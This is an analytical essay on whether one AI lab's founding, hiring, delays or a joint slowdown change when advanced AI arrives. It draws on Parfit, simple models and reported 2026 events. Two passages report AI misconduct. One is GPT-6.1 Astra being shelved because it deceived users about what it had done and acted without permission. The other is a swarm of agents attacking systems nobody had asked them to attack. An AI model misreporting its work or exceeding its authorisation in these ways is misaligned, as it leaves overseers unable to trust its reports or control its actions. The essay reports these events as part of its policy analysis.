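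If the money was replaceable, it did little harm or good. The case for the grant then depends on the board seat, and Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI. The reply defending the grant says Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but also says it is hard to establish what difference any board member makes. The right comparison is with the board OpenAI would have had without him, which might have included someone else with the same concerns.

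### When no one makes a difference alone

A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, an ethics institute, criticized MacAskill by quoting a Wall Street veteran. The veteran was asked how much everyone in the mortgage securitization industry would have to give to charity to undo the harm they had caused, and he answered that it was more than they had ever made. MacAskill could reply that if any one trader had not been there, others would have made the same deals, but every trader could say this, and the harm still happened.

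In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) explained how the trader's claim could be true and still be a bad excuse. He agreed that people should usually consider only the difference they make. If four people are enough to rescue a hundred trapped miners and five are available, the fifth should instead save ten people elsewhere, even though an equal share of the miners' rescue would be twenty lives.

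But Parfit thought it was a mistake to consider only single acts when several people cause harm together. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, neither shooter changes whether he dies. Both still act wrongly, because together they kill him. Parfit defined the responsible group as the smallest one whose members would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently, which excludes innocent bystanders.

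Parfit's definition also excuses some people who take part. Suppose that X gives a man a fatal poison. Y can't save him, but can save someone else by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly. Y wouldn't have done this if the man hadn't been poisoned. Only X could have prevented the man's death, so Parfit blamed only X.

This suggests a test for AI labs that say someone else will build it anyway. A careful lab resembles Y if a reckless rival is certain to build a dangerous system, the careful lab does some good by building too, and the careful lab would stop if the rival did. If the careful lab would build regardless, both labs belong to the group that is responsible, and neither can use the other as an excuse. A lab that makes the argument sincerely should therefore be able to say when it would stop.

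Philosophers disagree about whether people who judge actions only by their consequences can accept Parfit's view. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, described the difficulty that if no single act changes the result, a theory that judges each act by its results seems unable to condemn any of them. Eggleston (2003), in *Does Participation Matter?*, argued that Parfit was inconsistent because he blamed people for taking part in a joint harm but gave the fifth rescuer no credit for taking part in a joint rescue. Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, replied that each shot is wrong because of its causal role in the death, not merely because the shooter belongs to a group. On Petersson's view, a lab would share the blame only if its own work helped cause the harm.

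Parfit added that people who have done the best they can alone should ask whether they belong to a group that could do better, and should persuade the group to act differently if they can. The hazard-rate model shows how much this can matter for AI. The table assumes that five independent groups each have a 10% chance of success a year, and that halving a group's effort halves its chance.

| Who slows down | Combined rate per year | Average wait | Arrived within 5 years |
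|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 2 years | 92% |
| One group stops | 40% | 2.5 years | 86% |
| All five halve their effort | 25% | 4 years | 71% |
| Four groups stop | 10% | 10 years | 39% |
| All five stop | 0% | Never arrives | 0% |

If only one of the five groups halved its effort, the technology would be delayed by less than three months on average, so each group can truthfully say that its own restraint would achieve little. If all five halved their effort, the average delay would be two years. Each group also becomes harder to replace as others leave. The first group to stop adds half a year to the average wait, and the fourth adds five years.

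A technology can therefore be inevitable in histories that lack one lab but not in histories where all the labs hold back. People who called for a joint slowdown in 2026 were relying on this difference. The main weakness of such a plan is that newcomers might take over the work. If two new groups with a 10% rate each joined while the original five worked at half effort, the average wait would be only 2.2 years. Whether someone else will build it then depends on whether an agreement could cover everyone able to build it.

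### How belief in inevitability can make itself true

Whether labs hold back together depends partly on what each expects the others to do. Suppose two labs are deciding whether to build a risky system, and each values the possible results as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | The other lab holds back | The other lab builds |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 4 | 0 |
| We build | 3 | 2 |

Each lab does best by matching the other. If p is the probability that the other lab builds, holding back is worth 4 − 4p on average and building is worth 3 − p, so building is better when p is above one third. Two labs that each put the probability at 20% will both hold back. If confident speeches persuade them that it is 50%, both will build, and each will think it was right about the other, even though nothing about the technology has changed. But if building alone were worth 5 instead of 3, both labs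 would build whatever they believed about each other.

Glover described a similar but repeating process, which he called a spiral. When people sell a currency, others lose confidence in it and sell too. In the same way, people who expect AI to arrive whatever they do may stop campaigning for regulation, and others may then see the weaker campaign as hopeless. Glover warned that it is hard to predict when a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

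*The Power of Inevitability* (Nieborg, Karppi and boyd, 2025) argues that OpenAI has done a lot to spread the idea that advanced AI is inevitable. It analyzes 44 texts, including company posts, testimony to Congress, leaked emails, podcasts and magazine articles, and finds that OpenAI's leaders present the company as both the creator and the gatekeeper of AGI, which helps it influence the rules. In 2023, for example, OpenAI wrote of superintelligence that "stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might not work.

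Nieborg and colleagues analyzed what OpenAI said but didn't measure whether its statements changed anyone's decisions. They argued that AI can't be called inevitable because nobody can know all the possible choices and courses of action. This standard is too strict, because it would also stop us from saying a telephone was inevitable by 1900.

A belief can be correct even if it benefits the people who hold it. In its 2023 post, OpenAI gave reasons that others can check, such as falling costs and a growing number of builders. But the company's interest in the conclusion makes its word weak evidence. If OpenAI had a 90% chance of calling AI inevitable when that was true and an 80% chance when it was false, hearing the claim should raise a listener's confidence from 50% to only about 53%.

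*Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* (Eisikovits, 2024) uses the smartphone as its main example of a reversal. People came to see smartphones in teenagers' lives as unavoidable, until evidence of harm led American school districts to ban them. The bans are good evidence that people can change how they use an established technology, but smartphones didn't disappear.

To test whether talk of inevitability affects what people build, researchers could give engineers or investors, at random, the case for or against inevitability. They would then need to compare which jobs people take or which companies they fund, not just their opinions. Internal records would also help, especially if they showed that a lab had sped up because of a rival's project that turned out not to exist. If companies spent the same amounts whatever they believed about their rivals, expected profits would better explain their spending.

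Rumors of a rival's success prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which is some evidence that expectations can start a project. But OpenAI's models were improving quickly, so the company might have tried the problem soon anyway.

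## From a verdict on OpenAI to a decision today

Even if a historian proved that founding OpenAI was a mistake, an engineer with a job offer from Anthropic in December 2026 would still not know whether to accept it. A judgment about 2015 can guide a choice in 2026 only if three conditions hold.

A verdict on OpenAI can guide a decision today only if the verdict is right, which is hard to establish when guesses about OpenAI's effect on chatbots range from about six months to seven years. Today's situation also has to share whatever made the verdict true. If OpenAI mattered because few others would pay for an unproven idea, that reason disappears once many others will pay. Finally, the decision has to depend on the same quantity that the verdict measured.

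People often overlook the last condition. Even if OpenAI brought language models forward by three years, a leading lab that stopped work today would not necessarily delay AI by the same amount. OpenAI added a group to a small field, whereas a lab that stops now leaves behind many rivals who can use everything it has already published.

### What has changed since 2015

The table compares the two dates. Its last column gives a rough judgment of how much one lab matters now compared with 2015.

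| | 2015 | 2026 | One lab now matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | A handful of research groups, few of them interested in large language models | Three leading American labs, several other American companies and dozens in China | Less |
| Capital | About $1 billion pledged to OpenAI, of which it received about $130 million | Investors value Anthropic alone at more than $1 trillion | Less if it is new, perhaps more if it already leads |
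| Open-weight followers | No large language models to copy | Strong models from DeepSeek, Meta and others | Less |
| Governments | Almost no involvement | Voluntary commitments, proposed laws and talks between countries | More for form |
| AI's share of AI research | Negligible | AI writes most of the code at major labs | Probably more if it leads |

The clearest reason to think that one lab now has less effect on the date is that so many labs build models. But far fewer could quickly take over the lead. If a leader stopped, a company two years behind would not replace it within a month.

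Investors in 2026 will fund almost any credible lab, so if one founder decides against starting a company, the money can go to another. But training a frontier model now costs so much that a newcomer can't easily replace an established lab.

Companies that release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, limit how long a leader can hold a capability back, because nobody can recall a model once a follower has caught up and published it. But followers also learn from the leaders' results. If they depend heavily on those results, a slower leader would slow them too, and one lab would matter more than you would expect from the number of followers.

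Governments can now turn one lab's practice into a general rule. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access employees have. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed later that month, advocated similar steps for the whole industry. This doesn't prove that Anthropic's promise influenced the Accord, since OpenAI had made the same promise by then. But in 2015 there was no comparable process for a lab to influence.

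The last row is the hardest to judge. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that AI could hardly program four years earlier but now produced most of the code at the leading labs. By September he thought progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). If a lab's best model speeds up that lab's own research, a small lead can grow, and it matters more who has it, but the lead stays small if every lab has an equally good model within weeks. Either way, a month's delay holds back twice as much progress when progress is twice as fast.

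### How far a verdict should move an opinion

Suppose someone gives a 50% probability to the claim that one lab's slowing down today would matter, in the sense that it would delay advanced AI by at least several months. They then read a careful history which concludes that OpenAI made a large difference. Historians make mistakes, so the history might reach that conclusion whether or not the claim is true. Let the chance be 60% if the claim is true and 30% if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the reader's probability should rise to

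(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 67%.

This calculation assumes that the OpenAI case carries over to the present. If it doesn't, the history is no more likely to reach its conclusion when the claim is true than when it is false, so let the chance be 45% either way. With an even chance that the case carries over, the two chances become averages:

- **If the claim is true:** (0.6 + 0.45) / 2 = 52.5%
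- **If the claim is false:** (0.3 + 0.45) / 2 = 37.5%

The reader's probability then rises only to 0.525 / (0.525 + 0.375), or 58%. A historical finding that OpenAI made little difference would instead lower the probability to 36% if the case is certain to carry over, or to 43% if there is an even chance that it does.

With these numbers, a reader who starts at 50% gains about 1.7 percentage points for every 10% chance that the case carries over. The table applies this to four choices, and the claim in each row is that the choice would have a large effect. The chances in the third column are rough judgments.

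| Choice | What the effect depends on | Chance that the OpenAI case carries over | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding a lab | What one more lab adds | 50% | 58% |
| Joining a lab | How one worker differs from the replacement | 10% | 52% |
| Delaying one model | How soon rivals fill the gap | 30% | 55% |
| Slowing together | Whether the agreement covers everyone who could build | 10% | 52% |

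Such small changes matter only to someone whose probability is already close to the point where their decision would change. Suppose a delay would cost a lab $55 million and bring benefits it values at $100 million if one lab's slowing down matters, but no benefits if it doesn't. The lab should delay if it thinks the probability that slowing down matters is above 55%. An increase from 50% to 58% would change its decision, but an increase to 52% would not.

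Direct evidence can easily outweigh the history. Suppose researchers study several recent delays and get a result that is four times as likely in a world where one lab's slowing down matters as in one where it doesn't. Someone who starts at 50% should move to 80%, and someone already at 58% because of the history should move to 85%. Knowing about OpenAI then adds only five points.

### Founding a lab or joining one

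Founding a lab is the choice most like the one OpenAI's founders made. Anthropic's founders faced it more recently, and Amodei has said they expected the overall risk from AI to be lower with their company than without it. He describes a "race to the top" in which a careful lab publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its good practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to match those practices.

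His main evidence comes from hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says many joined because of a responsible practice there. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The evidence is the recollection of a chief executive with an obvious stake in it, and becoming interested in a practice is not the same as adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also worries that candidates may mention a practice to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. Other companies could then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

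A careful lab can also speed up the race. Amodei accepts that a leading company has more influence on its rivals and that being ahead accelerates the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to build superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. But by Amodei's account, a company can set an example from second place. Mowshowitz's objection is a strong one against trying to lead, but it has less force against someone founding a small lab in 2026. That lab would probably accelerate AI very little, though nobody might copy its practices either.

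A founder could get better evidence by looking at when each lab adopted particular safety practices. If rivals were much quicker to adopt the practices that Anthropic's recruits praised than equally useful ones that recruits never mentioned, that would support Amodei. To estimate the effect on timing, the founder would need to know how far behind the frontier other recent startups were after two or three years, and it would help to know what the investors would otherwise do with their money.

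For someone thinking of joining a lab, the difference between them and whoever would get the job instead matters most. What OpenAI did as a company is almost irrelevant. Pay alone doesn't show how much an applicant differs from their replacement. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Such salaries should attract many good applicants, which makes each one easier to replace, but a company may be paying that much because good applicants are scarce.

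Staff can sometimes affect what a lab releases. In September 2026 OpenAI abandoned a model after its researchers raised concerns during testing. This makes it more believable that a safety researcher can do some good inside a lab, but it doesn't show that any one researcher was indispensable. Staff can also have an effect by leaving. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, credits an Anthropic employee's public resignation that month with bringing the debate about AI safety to a wide audience.

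Besides asking what a lab would do without them, applicants can find out how long it took to fill a similar job after someone last turned one down. It would also be useful to know how often the team has changed or stopped a release, and whether it kept doing so after its most experienced members left.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that it was also more deceptive and didn't always tell users truthfully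 what it had or hadn't done. She said it also went ahead with tasks without permission more often, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

This is a case of a leading lab giving up a release, but it is weak evidence that one lab can slow AI down. OpenAI had already trained the model, and it turned to improving the safety of later models that it expected to be more capable. One of these, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited only weeks longer for a new model. OpenAI's research may not have slowed at all.

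It isn't clear how much OpenAI sacrificed for safety either. Customers don't want an agent that misreports its work and exceeds its instructions, so a company that cared only about sales might have made the same decision.

OpenAI's earlier slowdown is a closer test, because it affected development as well as release. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability the company classes as critical. OpenAI slowed the model's development. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company has since described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. OpenAI is the only source for that disadvantage, and it has an interest in seeming willing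 to accept it.

If a lab is L months ahead of its rivals and makes such a pause for d months while they continue at the same speed, it delays the frontier by L or d months, whichever is smaller. A lab with a two-month lead that pauses for three months delays the frontier by two months and ends up one month behind. If a rival was already level with the lab, the pause does not delay the frontier.

Anthropic has used similar reasoning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, Downes (2026) repeats the company's earlier statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. This is right if rivals carry on as before, but they might copy the pause, slow down because they feel less pressure, or speed up because they see a chance to take the lead.

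It also matters which milestone a lab delays, such as AI that fully automates AI research or AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effects of several measures. The AI Futures Project, which published the estimates, wants a much longer pause than Amodei does.

| Measure | Median delay |
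|---|---|
| Start one large training run six weeks late, but continue other research | 2–3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| Wait 14 days before using each new model for AI research | About 2 weeks for the first milestone, 4 weeks for the second |
| Wait 60–90 days instead | About 2 months for the first milestone, 3.5–5 months for the second |

The six-week delay has so little effect because researchers keep improving their methods while they wait. But a waiting period repeatedly interrupts the process in which each model helps build the next. These results are simulated and have wide uncertainty ranges, and Lifland thinks the first is slightly too low. The 60–90 day figures also generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to judge a delay only by its length.

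Researchers could learn more from the delays that have already happened. They could compare rivals' release dates and spending before and after August and September 2026, and find out whether customers left OpenAI. OpenAI's internal schedules would show when it had expected to finish the next model and whether its staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for research. Current figures on the gaps between labs would put an upper limit on what one lab could achieve by stopping alone, if the others didn't react.

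### Amodei's two essays and a joint slowdown

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described humanity's passage to powerful AI as "both turbulent and inevitable", and thought AI's creation had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. He called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable." He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democratic countries held back, authoritarian countries would carry on.

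In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

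He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab admits outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The two essays conflict less than they seem to. Amodei's January claim that powerful AI was inevitable did not specify when it would arrive. The September plan concerns its timing and how carefully companies build it. Amodei can consistently believe that AI was bound to come and that people can still choose to take longer building it.

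The January essay also allowed for what it called a slight moderation. If the United States and its allies denied chips to authoritarian countries, they could gain a lead of a few years and use some of that time to be more cautious. Amodei added that better evidence of imminent danger might justify much stronger action, and by September he thought he had such evidence.

They do conflict over how much slowing is possible. In January Amodei thought powerful AI might be only one or two years away. In September he hoped to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, which could double the wait. That is hard to call slight, so either he was too pessimistic in January about what people could agree to, or his September plan is too ambitious. He also warned in January that believing in inevitable doom is self-fulfilling, and the same danger applies to his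 own claim that others would build the technology nearly as fast.

Amodei's position on a complete stop has changed little. In November, he still called stopping or pausing AI infeasible and undesirable. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. These statements are compatible if he thinks such a freeze is very unlikely.

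Amodei also explained why he hadn't wanted a slowdown in 2023, when others called for one. The models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people much, so he thought researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the value of a delay depends on when it happens, and we can't infer much about the value of a year now from the years that OpenAI may have taken from safety researchers before 2022. But this view is also convenient for him, because the company he runs released its own models in 2023.

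Altman and Musk both supported the September essay within hours. Altman agreed that frontier AI development should be paced and promised that OpenAI would also let in outside evaluators, while Musk wrote "Dario is right", according to Berkowitz. Musk had said in July that nobody could stop or slow superintelligent AI, and he sells data center capacity to Anthropic. Later in September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down and called for global standards (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

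Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives, believed that Amodei was sincere but put his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf pointed out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale. This is a fair reason for suspicion but not a decisive one, because a founder who believed that a careful company had to stay in front would also want the money.

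Karpf's objection to the evaluators is stronger. He argued that bank supervisors can restrain banks only because the government can punish the banks. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the lab's own staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs at the lab, and evaluators who earn the same will depend on the lab's investors for their pay. He expected the result to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

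Karpf was less fair in saying that Amodei wanted the industry to regulate itself. The September essay asked governments to require evaluators at other frontier labs. In November, in a passage Lifland quotes, Amodei went further and proposed that the government be able to block both the release of dangerous models and their use inside a company. Such a law would address Karpf's point about enforcement but not his point about pay.

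Other critics saw an attempt to limit competition. Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, thought the labs might be sincere but would also benefit strategically from a slower pace. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called the plan "a cartel by another name" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Whether he is right depends on the rules. Limits on only the most capable models would help smaller companies catch up, but expensive requirements for everyone would protect the leaders.

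Competition law is also a practical obstacle. OpenAI revealed in mid-September that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Some legal experts think an agreement to pause together could count as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei wanted the government to mediate or grant waivers, but OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, didn't expect to need a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, doubted Congress could pass anything soon.

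By the end of November, the first step had progressed the most. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman proposed shared standards and limits on how far superintelligent AI may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to show that their safeguards work before passing each limit, but the proposal did not specify the first limit. None of this is yet a binding agreement to slow down.

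A verdict on OpenAI helps little in judging such an agreement. One lab's absence in 2015 might have changed almost nothing, but if five equal labs all halved their effort, the average wait for a technology would double. Rivals' reactions to GPT-3 and ChatGPT are more relevant, because a slowdown among the leaders will last longer if the other labs depend on them for ideas and for proof that those ideas work.

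How long it needs to last is also disputed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk, so a shorter American lead might be enough.

The best evidence would come from a trial. Anthropic has committed to an experiment in which it waits 14 days before using new models for AI research. If several labs did the same, evaluators could check whether they complied, and researchers could measure whether Chinese and open-weight developers closed the gap faster than before. If those developers also slowed down, they had probably been relying on the leading labs. If they didn't, the American labs could slow down alone only until they lost their lead.
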